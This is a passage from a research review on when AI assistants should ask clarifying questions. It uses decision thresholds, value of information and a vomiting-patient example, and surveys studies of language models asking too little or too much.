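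Suppose also that one sender in ten has a relevant long-term condition, such as diabetes, and that a quarter of those people are urgent cases. Out of every 100 senders, the 10 with a condition account for 2.5 of the 3 urgent cases, leaving 0.5 among the other 90. The assistant asks about long-term conditions, and everyone answers truthfully.

| Answer | Share of senders | Urgent cases in this group | Loss from home advice | Loss from referral | Better action |
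|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 25% | 25 | 3.75 | Referral |
| No | 90% | 0.56% | 0.56 | 4.97 | Home advice |

The average loss after the answer is 0.1 × 3.75 + 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.88. The question is therefore worth about 2.1.

This depends on people recognising their condition in the question. If half of those who have one answer "no", perhaps because they don't think of a "sugar problem" as a long-term condition, the average loss is about 1.94 and the value of the question halves to about 1.06. In this example, rewording the question so that everyone understands it adds as much value as asking the badly worded version.

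The assistant could instead give a broad answer, with home advice followed by a list of warning signs. If 60% of the urgent cases seek help because of the list, the other 40% produce a loss of 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2. The well-worded question beats this only if the effort of answering it adds less than about 0.3 to the loss, and the badly worded one does worse even if answering it takes no effort. But the 1.2 figure assumes that nobody with a harmless illness acts on the warnings. If one in ten of them went to urgent care, the loss from the broad answer would rise to about 1.7.

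### When to act without asking

Doctors have reasoned this way since the 1970s. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. In the vomiting example, the threshold between home advice and referral is a 5/105, or about 4.8%, probability of an urgent cause.

Pauker and Kassirer later added two thresholds for when a test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* defines both. At the testing threshold, a doctor is indifferent between ruling the disease out and testing for it. At the test-treatment threshold, the doctor is indifferent between testing and starting treatment straight away. A test is worth doing only when the probability of disease is between the two thresholds.

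*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives formulas for both thresholds, based on the test's accuracy, its cost and any harm it does. The question about long-term conditions can be treated as a test whose burden on the user is 0.5. If users with urgent causes and users with harmless ones answer "yes" at the rates in the table, the question is worth asking when the probability of an urgent cause is between about 1% and 19%. The range is narrower for a question that takes more effort.

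By the vomiting patient's last message, the probability of an emergency is surely well above 19%. If an assistant replied by asking for a blood glucose reading, it would delay advice that almost no reading should change.

Böttcher and Felder also work out the best order for several tests. When one positive result is enough to justify treatment, the order doesn't change what the tests reveal overall, but it affects how many the patient needs. The same should hold for questions about red flags. If the questions are equally easy to answer, the assistant should start with the one most likely to get a "yes", because a "yes" makes the others unnecessary.

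### Informative questions that change nothing

Researchers often choose questions by their information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty that an answer brings. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) gives the example of a GP who considers four diagnoses equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The GP then learns that the patient's chest pain comes on with exertion, which raises the probability of one diagnosis to 70% and lowers the others to 10% each. The remaining uncertainty is 1.36 bits, so the information gain is 0.64 bits.

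A question can have a high information gain but no value if the answer wouldn't change the advice. Suppose that 3% of people who are vomiting have an urgent cause, and the rest are split equally between food poisoning and a stomach virus. Suppose also that when asked whether anyone else who shared the meal is ill, everyone with food poisoning says yes, everyone with a virus says no, and half of those with an urgent cause say yes. The answer provides about 0.97 bits of information about the cause, but the probability of an urgent cause is still 3% whatever the person says, so the advice stays the same.

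The question about long-term conditions provides only about 0.07 bits, because most people answer "no", as expected, and remain very unlikely to be urgent cases. But the question is still worth 2.1. An assistant that chose the most informative question would ask about the meal instead and miss the diabetes.

Information gain doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* similarly distinguishes tests that make a correct diagnosis more likely from tests that lead to the best outcome. These can differ because mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one may be much worse than the opposite mistake.

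Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared value of information with information gain by building a version of the same assistant for each. Both versions answered ambiguous factual questions and could ask a simulated user what was meant. With a small Llama model, the version that used value of information reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The version that used information gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. The scores are too close to show much, but the extra questions clearly achieved little.

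*Uncertainty and Denial* notes that people often want to know things that cannot affect what they do, and *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* attributes this partly to a desire to reduce uncertainty early. The vomiting patient might simply want to know whether last night's chicken was to blame. If so, an explanation is part of what they need, and its absence should count as a loss in the calculation.

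An answer can also be useful because it gives permission. "Shall I book the appointment?" may be worth asking even if the assistant is sure the user will agree. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore treats a question as having some value if the answer changes the assistant's beliefs, what the user has authorised, or the value of later actions.

### Bayesian selection of questions

To calculate either measure, an assistant has to predict how each possible answer would change its beliefs. In Bayesian selection, it starts with a probability for each possible meaning, updates those probabilities for every answer a question might receive, and chooses the question with the best expected result. This is difficult with ordinary language because nobody can list every possible meaning.

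Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, get round this by having a language model produce a sample:

1. The model writes several different solutions that all fit the request.
2. It writes several possible questions.
3. It works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one.
4. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain, after subtracting a cost for answering it.
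5. It adds the user's answer to the request and starts again.

If every solution is equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. For example, a user might request a function that searches for an item in a list. The model might write a program that reports true or false, one that returns the item's position or nothing, one that returns the position but fails if the item is missing, or one that lists every position. Asking whether the user wants a position or a true-or-false answer separates only the first program from the others, while asking what should happen when the item is missing separates all four.

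A question with many possible answers can provide more information, but in the extreme case the user has to read every solution and pick one. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions that have few possible answers but still divide the solutions evenly. They suspect that models are better at writing solutions than at judging questions directly, and their method uses that strength.

The method suits programming better than medicine. If an assistant drew 20 explanations for the vomiting at random, in proportion to how common they are, more than half of the samples would contain no urgent cause. Kobalczyk and colleagues encourage varied solutions, partly by asking the model for a diverse list, and this should help. But even with the right explanations in the sample, the method prefers even splits, so it would underrate a question to which only one person in ten answers "yes". It would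 be safer to add the dangerous causes deliberately and weight them by the harm of missing them.

The method also assumes that users answer correctly. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat mistakes and "I don't know" answers as random noise and leave them out. This omission is serious when the question is about something the person cannot judge, such as which type of dizziness they have.

### Guessing what most people want

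Guessing a person's preferences raises a different problem, because a guess that suits most people may repeatedly fail the same minority. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model. For example, a traveller who wants an itinerary may belong to a group that likes museums or one that likes cafés, without matching that group's tastes exactly.

In the model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences. A user belongs to one group with probability α and to the other with probability 1 − α. The two groups have opposite preferences on everything, but each of a user's preferences flips with probability p. The assistant knows these probabilities but not the user's group. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, getting B of them wrong. The user's utility is n − k − B, so answering a question lowers utility as much as one wrong guess.

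Suppose a user has ten preferences, each with a 10% chance of differing from the norm for the user's group. If the groups are the same size, guessing all ten gives an average utility of 5. Asking about one raises it to about 7.4, because the answer usually reveals the user's group, which improves the other nine guesses. When that chance is close to 50%, an answer reveals little about the other preferences, and it is better to ask nothing.

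If one group contains 90% of users, guessing what that group wants gives an average utility of 8.2, and asking one question lowers it to about 7.4. Even an unusual answer only makes the user equally likely to belong to either group, so the assistant has no reason to change its other guesses. The best policy on average is to ask nothing, which gives members of the majority nine of their ten preferences on average and members of the minority one.

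Park and colleagues also consider an objective that gives extra weight to the users who fare worst. As this weight increases, the best number of questions can rise at first but eventually falls, partly because asking questions lowers utility so much in the model that asking about all ten preferences would leave everyone with a utility of zero.

One experiment used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. It treated each person's top two as liked and counted each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As the worst-off users were given more weight, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. How much to ask therefore depends partly on a judgement about fairness, which cannot be derived from the preference data.

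The sushi data also show a weakness in judging questions one at a time. Average utility did not improve until the third question, so an assistant that considered only the next question would not have asked any. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness.

In the vomiting example, people with a long-term condition are also a minority of one in ten, but missing an emergency is harmful enough to justify the question even on average. Minorities are more likely to be neglected when a mistake does each person only moderate harm. For instance, a tenant with an unusual type of tenancy may keep getting advice meant for the usual type. Park and colleagues say their model is highly stylised, and it assumes that every user finds a question equally burdensome.

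### What a question costs the user

Researchers often model asking as carrying a fixed penalty for each question. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, show why this is too simple. They hid details from descriptions of photographs and trained a model to recover as many as possible by questioning a simulated user. They then asked 76 people to describe a picture to either the trained or the untrained model and to answer up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

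People answered a median of three questions per picture. With the trained model they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, and the resulting descriptions were closer to the picture. They also finished sooner, in about 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions and answers were longer, so the total number of words rose from about 195 to 267. Whether that is less effort depends on whether someone minds the extra reading and typing more than the extra interruptions. The participants had the picture in front of them, so they could look up any answer.

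Asking more questions may not help, even if the user is willing to answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that as the number of questions grew, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller proportion of the questions.

Asking a question also causes delay. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) counts both the interruption and the waiting time as drawbacks of asking. An agent writing software may lose an hour waiting for an answer. For the vomiting patient, every exchange before "go to hospital" postpones treatment.

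Some people will leave without answering. Suppose the assistant replies to the vomiting message with only the question, and everyone who leaves stays at home. If 10% leave, the average loss rises from 0.88 to about 1.09. If more than about 15% leave, the broad answer is better, even if the question adds no loss for everyone else. That limit would be lower if the sickest people are the most likely to give up, which seems plausible.

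Dong and colleagues warn that clarifying questions may ask for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms. A full list of medicines could reveal a psychiatric illness or HIV to anyone who later reads the chat. Considering the value of information gives some protection, because a fact that would not change the reply is not worth asking for. In some cases a narrower question, such as whether the person takes insulin, would be enough.

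Clarifying questions can also have benefits apart from the information they gather. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They rated the replies 5.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.4 without questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also felt less need to double-check the replies, which is a benefit only if the replies are more reliable.

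Sometimes a wrong guess is less trouble than a question. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed the simulated user to correct an answer, their assistant learned to rely on corrections. With the small Llama model, it needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and it scored slightly higher than when the first answer was final. This works if the user can recognise a mistake. A user may see at once that a command produces the wrong file extension, but the vomiting patient cannot tell that advice about food poisoning is wrong for them.

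### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that no chatbot has the information that 3% of such messages are urgent, or that a missed emergency is twenty times as bad as a wasted trip. Willis points out that how common a disease is varies between settings, and that many of the available figures come from hospital patients, who differ from GP patients. The list of possible causes may also be incomplete when the conversation begins.

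The losses are no easier to estimate. Doctors have no agreed method of setting the therapeutic threshold, despite several attempts to quantify it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* says doctors usually weigh harm and benefit by intuition. They may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

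Asking a language model for the probabilities does not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues found that their models' estimates were reasonably accurate in a game of guessing animals but less accurate in medical diagnosis. Their method still matched or beat the best simpler strategy in 18 of 20 conditions, and it asked more questions about diseases than about animals because a correct diagnosis carried ten times the reward. But in one series of tests, it did worse than the best simpler strategy at the two highest penalties for asking a question, and at the highest it would have done better to ask nothing.

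However, a decision can be clear even when the figures are uncertain. In the vomiting example, a question with a penalty of 0.5 is worth asking whether the probability of an urgent cause is 2% or 10%. The answer would also change the advice for some people if the penalty for an unnecessary referral were anything from about 0.6 to 33, instead of 5. The choice between asking and giving a broad answer is much more sensitive to the figures. If the warning list reached 75% of urgent cases instead of 60%, the broad answer would be better even if asking carried no penalty.

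A few rules of thumb need only rough judgements:

- Work out what advice would follow from each likely answer, and drop the question if the advice would be the same.
- Ask about a rare but dangerous cause before trying to tell common, harmless ones apart.
- If the person has already said enough to justify urgent care, tell them to get it before asking anything else.
- Guess first if the person would notice a wrong guess and could easily correct it.
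- Ask one or two questions that the person can answer, and leave out those that would merely complete the picture.

For the opening message about vomiting, these rules favour asking about regular medicines or injections, but not about who else ate the meal. They don't determine whether the assistant should give some advice before asking.

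## How language models behave when information is missing

Hua and colleagues tested whether chatbots ask patients the most useful questions. They wrote four scripts in which a patient's short first message could invite home-care advice and later messages reveal a possible danger. In one, the patient is vomiting, and a question about regular medicines or injections is more useful than one about the meal. In another, a 60-year-old man with a stomach ache and nausea, which can be signs of a heart problem, plans to drink alcohol and go to sleep. The third patient has chest pain, and the fourth has a sore calf that turns out to be swollen after a long journey, a possible sign of a blood clot. The researchers use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between such messages and a problem that a clinician could work on.

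In July 2026, three models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude received each script under two conditions. In the baseline condition, they saw only the patient's messages. In the other, they first received a short four-step instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the assessment of urgency, say plainly whether a risky plan is safe, recommend a level of care, and write a summary that the patient can read to a clinician.

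| Behaviour | Baseline | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply to the vomiting message asked about long-term illness or medicines | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Model corrected a dangerous plan once the patient had stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
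| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Several baseline replies gave advice and asked questions in the same message, so the main effect of the instruction was to put the questions first. In the calf case, all three baseline models recommended treatment for a muscle strain before asking anything about clots. In the chest pain case, however, every baseline model opened with emergency warning signs and asked questions. The models were apparently cautious when the first message sounded alarming. This is little help to someone who has already decided that their symptoms are food poisoning, because their message may not sound alarming.

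The scripts could not fully test questioning because the patient mentions the skipped injection in the third message whatever the model has asked. The researchers therefore reran the vomiting and calf cases with another language model as the patient, which gave clinical facts only in reply to questions. Diabetes came up in one of three baseline runs and in none of the three runs with the instruction. At a fixed point the simulated patient revealed the skipped insulin anyway, and every model recognised the danger, though they had not asked about missed insulin.

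The wording of the instruction may be partly responsible. The published summary lists age, location, severity, timing, how the symptoms are changing, and danger signs as things to ask about. It omits existing illnesses and medicines, although a doctor's routine history covers both. The long car journey, by contrast, came up in all six calf runs.

This was a small demonstration. Each model ran once per script and condition, so the 12 results in each column are repeated tests of four cases, and a difference between one in three and none in three is not meaningful. The researchers scored the transcripts themselves and knew which condition they were reading. No script included a patient whose harmless explanation was correct, so the experiment can't show how many people with ordinary food poisoning would face unnecessary questions. The change from nine to zero is hard to attribute to chance,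 but it mostly shows that the models followed the instruction.

### Counting the missing facts

With a realistic patient, people can disagree about which question a model should have asked. Huang and colleagues avoid this in MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems built so that the missing facts are known. *QuestBench* covers problems with one missing fact, so a single question ends the exchange. In MT-InfoSeek, the number of missing facts (the degree k defined earlier) can reach 4, and a model also has to judge when it has asked enough. The problems cover logic, school mathematics, gene regulation and clinical guidelines, with a game of twenty questions as a less structured test.

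MT-InfoSeek scores the questioning and the answer separately. *Final sufficiency* records whether the facts a model obtained leave only one possible answer, and *final accuracy* records whether its answer was right. A model can guess the right answer without having enough facts. In an earlier medical test called MediQ, a medium-sized model answered roughly 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone. Similarly, a chatbot that sent every vomiting person to hospital would be right about the patient with diabetes without learning about the insulin. To make guessing less effective, MT-InfoSeek presents each problem in several versions that begin identically but have different answers.

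The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always detected that something was missing. When asked how many facts a logic puzzle lacked, they answered "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete puzzles. They were much worse at counting the missing facts. When two or more were missing, fewer than half of their answers were correct. With exactly two missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high.

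Choosing which facts to ask for was even harder. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the puzzles with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the puzzles when the researchers supplied all the missing values, so the difficulty was in working out what to ask.

When the models could ask one question at a time, they often stopped before they had enough information to determine the answer. A poor first question did little harm. For 12 of 14 models, conversations whose first useful question came second ended with enough information at most five percentage points less often than those that began with a useful question. Persistence mattered more as the puzzles got harder. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and having enough information at the end rose from 0.19 with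 one missing fact to 0.66 in the hardest puzzles.

Spreading a fixed number of questions over several turns also often worked better than asking them all at once, presumably because each answer can guide the next question. This is a reason to doubt the common habit of ending a reply with a list of four questions. In the mathematics problems, however, models that could ask for only one fact per turn often stopped asking early and guessed.

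The clinical problems follow published diagnostic pathways, which set an order for the questions. For pelvic pain, for example, the doctor needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even when they eventually obtained every necessary fact. Obtaining the facts was the best predictor of a correct answer, and the order was generally the second best. However, the models chose the order themselves, so a wrong order may be a sign that a model had lost track of the pathway rather than the reason it failed.

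A model can also get useful answers and still fail to draw the right conclusion from them. In a twenty questions experiment, researchers gave different models the same finished transcript and asked each to name the object. Some models identified it much more reliably than others. Most models eliminated many candidates early but struggled to distinguish between the few similar ones that remained.

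MT-InfoSeek is easier than a real consultation. A program or language model that knows the answer responds to the questions, and every question counts as equally burdensome. The responses also stay consistent, whereas a real patient may change their description of dizziness after six minutes. The clinical problems test whether a model can follow a pathway, and the researchers say success would not show that it was ready for patients.

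### Research agents that answer a different question

Incomplete requests cause similar trouble outside medicine. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* studies deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. It first examines how three junior academics reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 cases, the final question added information missing from the first. The missing information included the scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

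They then removed such details from published test questions and gave both versions to three agents. Removing all the details lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the question set. Removing preferences usually had little effect, but removing the scope or the technical terms often had a larger one.

One question was about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mainly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the test, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so a reader could check every reference in such a report without discovering that it was about the wrong patients.

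The size of the drop is not a fair measure of the agents' faults, because the judge scored each answer against details the agent had never seen, so any agent that answered straight away would have lost some marks. How seldom the agents asked the user for clarification is more telling. When all the details were missing, two of them asked in at most 2% of runs, and GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18%.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign the agent had noticed missing information. This does not show that stating an assumption makes a report worse, because agents may do it mainly when a request is so vague that any guess is likely to fail. The scores also leave out the benefit to a reader who sees a wrong assumption and corrects it.

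### Coding agents that rarely ask

Software repair is a useful test because a computer can check whether a fix works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the descriptions of 500 well-described software bugs, removing much of the detail. Coding agents tried to fix the bugs using the full description, the short one, or the short one with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full version.

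The agents almost never asked questions unless their prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to ask, every model fixed more faults than it had from the short description alone, a relative improvement of up to 74%, but none did as well as with the full description. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of that level, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%.

In a second experiment, the agents received full and short descriptions at random and decided whether to ask questions. The mildest prompt said only that they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that questions were critical to success. In this table, "missed" means the agent did not ask about a short description, and "needless" means it asked about a full one.

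| Model | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Of these models, only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds with the stronger prompt. Llama went from asking about half the time to asking almost always, DeepSeek asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and Qwen never asked at all. An instruction that helps one model can therefore be useless or counterproductive for another, which is a reason for caution about the tidy result Hua and colleagues got with three newer models.

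More questions did not necessarily lead to better repairs. When required to ask questions, Qwen asked roughly six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they repaired similar proportions of the faults. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about program details that a user was unlikely to know.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and their simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. The shortened descriptions also had less technical detail than real users' vague reports tend to include. The gaps should therefore have been easy to notice, which makes the models' failure to ask about them more striking.

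### Doctors who query patient records

Tests that use prewritten questions can understate how often people's questions need clarification. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, studied a system that turns ordinary questions into searches of a hospital database. The system asked for clarification 24.8% of the time when doctors and other health professionals wrote their own questions, compared with 1.8% for questions the researchers had written in advance.

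The developers designed this system to ask clarifying questions, so the 24.8% does not show that models ask unprompted. Some participants complained of too much clarification, so some of the questions may not have been useful. But the gap between the two figures suggests that a test made up of carefully written questions would miss most of the difficulty.

These users knew the medical vocabulary. Of the 42 exchanges that involved clarification, 64% depended on clinical knowledge or knowledge of the records, such as which patients to count or how to define a measurement. A doctor can know exactly what an infection is without having decided which database entries should count as one. One round of clarification was enough in 36 of the 42 exchanges.

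Fourteen physicians also compared the conversational system with a single-reply version that guessed what they meant and explained its guess. They rated the conversational system 85.9 out of 100 for usability and the single-reply version 68.2. The difference can't be attributed to clarifying questions alone, because only the conversational system allowed follow-up requests. Two of the physicians said they would still prefer the single-reply version for simple questions.

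### Models that keep asking

Some models have the opposite fault once a conversation is under way. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short conversations with simulated users. Some users answered precisely, while others were vague, changed the subject, contradicted themselves, got facts wrong or refused to clarify. At each turn the model had to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference label.

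The researchers conclude that models tend to answer too early, and do so more as a conversation continues. The evidence for an increase is mixed. All ten models chose less accurately at the second turn than at the first, but three improved at the third. The conversations with precise and refusing users had ended by then, so the later figures cover a different mix of users.

The models asked too many questions in both of those groups. When users refused to clarify, the right choice was to answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 14.5% of the time. Seven of the ten models were wrong more often than right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice for only 36.8% of users who had given a precise reply. A patient who answers "type 1 diabetes, missed last night's insulin" needs to be told what to do, and another question would delay that.

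These models asked much more readily than the coding agents, probably because the test presented asking as one of two options. Su and Cardie (2026) found a similar contrast in *Knowing but Not Showing*. Models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they seldom asked for clarification when they simply had to reply.

### Do ratings of single replies explain it?

The most common explanation for why language models answer without asking a clarifying question is that people who rate single replies may prefer a full answer, since the benefit of a question appears only after someone has answered it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

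*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this could happen. A user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides a program immediately, but the program also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not want. The other reply asks about such choices first. A language model that rated each reply's helpfulness preferred the first, although its program was wrong. A score that took the next few turns into account strongly favoured the second. This is a single case judged by a machine, but it is the mistake the explanation predicts.

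The explanation also fits models that have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. In the vomiting case, the models recognised the danger of missed insulin, and a short instruction was enough to make them put questions first. The instruction could not have given them the ability to ask, so they must already have had it.

A preference for complete answers does not explain some other findings. The models in MT-InfoSeek underestimated the number of missing facts in a multiple-choice test, where a quick answer had no advantage over a correct one. Su and Cardie found that models asked questions less often when they had retrieved documents to read, whether or not the user's question was ambiguous. A preference for complete answers would not obviously produce that difference, nor does it explain why some models keep questioning a user who has already answered.

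Coding and research agents may have learned from their tasks to guess instead of asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* points out that developers typically train and test research agents on fully specified questions. An agent that has seen only complete tasks has had no reason to learn when to ask, so it may invent a missing value. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents using software tools tended to make up missing details rather than ask for them.

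A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on ratings from people who saw only the next reply and the other on ratings from people who saw how the conversation ended. None of these studies did that with human raters. For now, single-reply ratings plausibly explain why models answer before asking questions, but they are a poor explanation of why models choose the wrong questions when they do ask.

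### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues came closest to such a test, with simulated users in place of people. They worked with short factual questions that have more than one accepted answer, for example because "football" means different games to different people. Their method has six steps:

1. Treat each accepted answer as a separate user who had that meaning in mind.
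2. Have the model write several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a simulated user reply to each clarifying question according to the intended meaning.
4. Have a model give each user a final answer.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the right answer, and score the direct answer in the same way. If there is a tie, prefer the direct answer.
6. Train the model to favour the replies with higher scores.

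They compared this with a reward model that other researchers had trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of accepted answers that a system found with the share of its own answers that were right.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
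| Always asks, with single-reply ratings added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with later answers scored | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with later answers scored | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring the later answers worked best for all three models, while single-reply ratings gave mixed results. This is good evidence that people or models who see only a question judge its usefulness poorly. It doesn't show that their ratings stop a model from asking, because every system in this comparison always asked.

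The version that could choose whether to ask did much worse. It asked in roughly 56% to 61% of cases and scored only a few points higher than direct answering. With Llama 2, its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, while asking at random at the same rate would have matched them 52.1% of the time. It was somewhat better at predicting when its direct answer would be right, so it may have learned more about the limits of its knowledge than about ambiguity.

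Asking also improved the answers to unambiguous questions, with Llama 2's score rising from 25.4 to 38.3. The researchers take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. The gain may instead have come from hints, since the simulated users knew the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still narrow the choice. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer cannot give that kind of help.

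### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu and colleagues extend the idea beyond a single question and answer. For each possible reply, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a few turns. The training program then scores the whole exchange and averages the results over several simulated continuations:

reward = average of (success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity)

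A clarifying question gets a high reward if it leads to a better result without much extra text. An unnecessary one should get a lower reward because it makes the conversation longer. Simulating two turns ahead offered a good balance between better results and the computing required.

The researchers trained a small Llama 3.1 model in this way and compared it with the same model under a prompt that encouraged questions. The trained model completed 13.0% of programming tasks, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5%. In the document-writing task, rewarding only the immediate reply produced worse results. This supports the claim that the time horizon of the reward matters, though the test again used simulated users and a machine judge.

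In a further test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the ordinary one, and people finished in 10.4% less time. People took longest with the model that had only a prompt telling it to ask questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". The participants were writing blog posts, stories and personal statements, so they could easily recognise a result they didn't like, whereas a patient can't easily recognise a wrong explanation for their symptoms.

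The training made the model ask for clarification more often, even when the question was clear. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. More than a quarter of people with a clear question would therefore have had to answer a clarifying question first.

The training improves the model's choices overall only if more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. If half are ambiguous, the trained model makes the right choice 62.6% of the time and the original 53.3%. If only one in ten is ambiguous, the figures are about 70% and 83%. This calculation treats failing to ask for needed clarification and asking for it needlessly as equally bad. That might be reasonable when someone wants help with a blog post, but not when they may have ketoacidosis.

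### A separate component that decides what to ask

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and add a system that controls the conversation. Luo and colleagues built one called ClarifyAgent, which uses the same model in several roles. One component extracts facts from the user's messages and detects contradictions. Another predicts the type of user, such as precise or vague. A third keeps a list of the required facts and marks each as known, missing or contradictory. A planner then decides whether to ask about one of these facts or to answer.

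This approach raised the share of correct choices from 71.2% to 88.4% with a small Llama model, and from 57.9% to 88.0% with a small Qwen model. Llama improved most with users who refused to clarify, from 44.4% to 81.7%. Qwen did worse with precise users, falling from 96.6% to 85.3%. Each reply needs five runs of the model, which adds expense and possibly delay.

The result probably overstates how well the system would work elsewhere. The system predicts a user's type by choosing from the same six types that the researchers used to create the test, and real users vary more than that. The score also measures only whether the system chose to ask or answer at the right moment, not whether its final answers were any better.

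A clear advantage of a separate list over a general instruction to ask questions is that a developer can decide what goes on it. The system's performance depends on that list. If the model draws it up after reading "maybe food poisoning", it may include only the last meal, fever and diarrhoea, and the planner will treat the information as complete once it has all three. A clinician could instead put existing illnesses and regular medicines on the list for every conversation about symptoms. The system would then ask about them even when nothing had suggested diabetes, as a doctor does when taking a history.

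## Answering broadly, with or without questions

A list of required facts helps only if the user supplies them. Some users will not reply, so an assistant can give a broad answer and add questions for anyone willing to continue.

### Three kinds of broad answer

An assistant could answer the vomiting message broadly in three ways:

- A list of possibilities might include food poisoning, a stomach virus, a side effect of a medicine and a complication of diabetes.
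- A conditional answer links each piece of advice to a fact, for example "If you have diabetes, call a doctor now. If you're otherwise healthy, rest and take small sips of water."
- A hedged answer gives advice for the likeliest case and then adds general warnings, such as to see a doctor if the symptoms are severe or you have a serious medical condition.

These answers leave the reader with different amounts of work. The patient learns from the list that diabetes is relevant but still has to decide which cause is likely and what to do about it. They only have to recognise their own situation to use the conditional answer, which is easy if the wording is familiar ("diabetes, or any problem with your blood sugar"). A hedged answer, such as ChatGPT's reply to this message, is the hardest to use because the patient has to judge what counts as severe or serious.

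A condition in an answer works like a question that the reader answers silently. The patient learns from either "If you have diabetes" or "Do you have diabetes?" that diabetes matters, but the assistant learns something only if it asks the question and gets a reply. Five yes-or-no facts can combine in 32 ways, so the assistant has to include only the few conditions that would change what the person should do.

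Conditional answers suit some misframed requests too. An assistant could name a mould cleaner for the tenant and add, "If the mould keeps coming back because of a leak, tell your landlord, who may have to repair it." A tenant who has already written to the landlord loses only a few seconds reading the extra sentence.

### Safety-netting as a conditional answer
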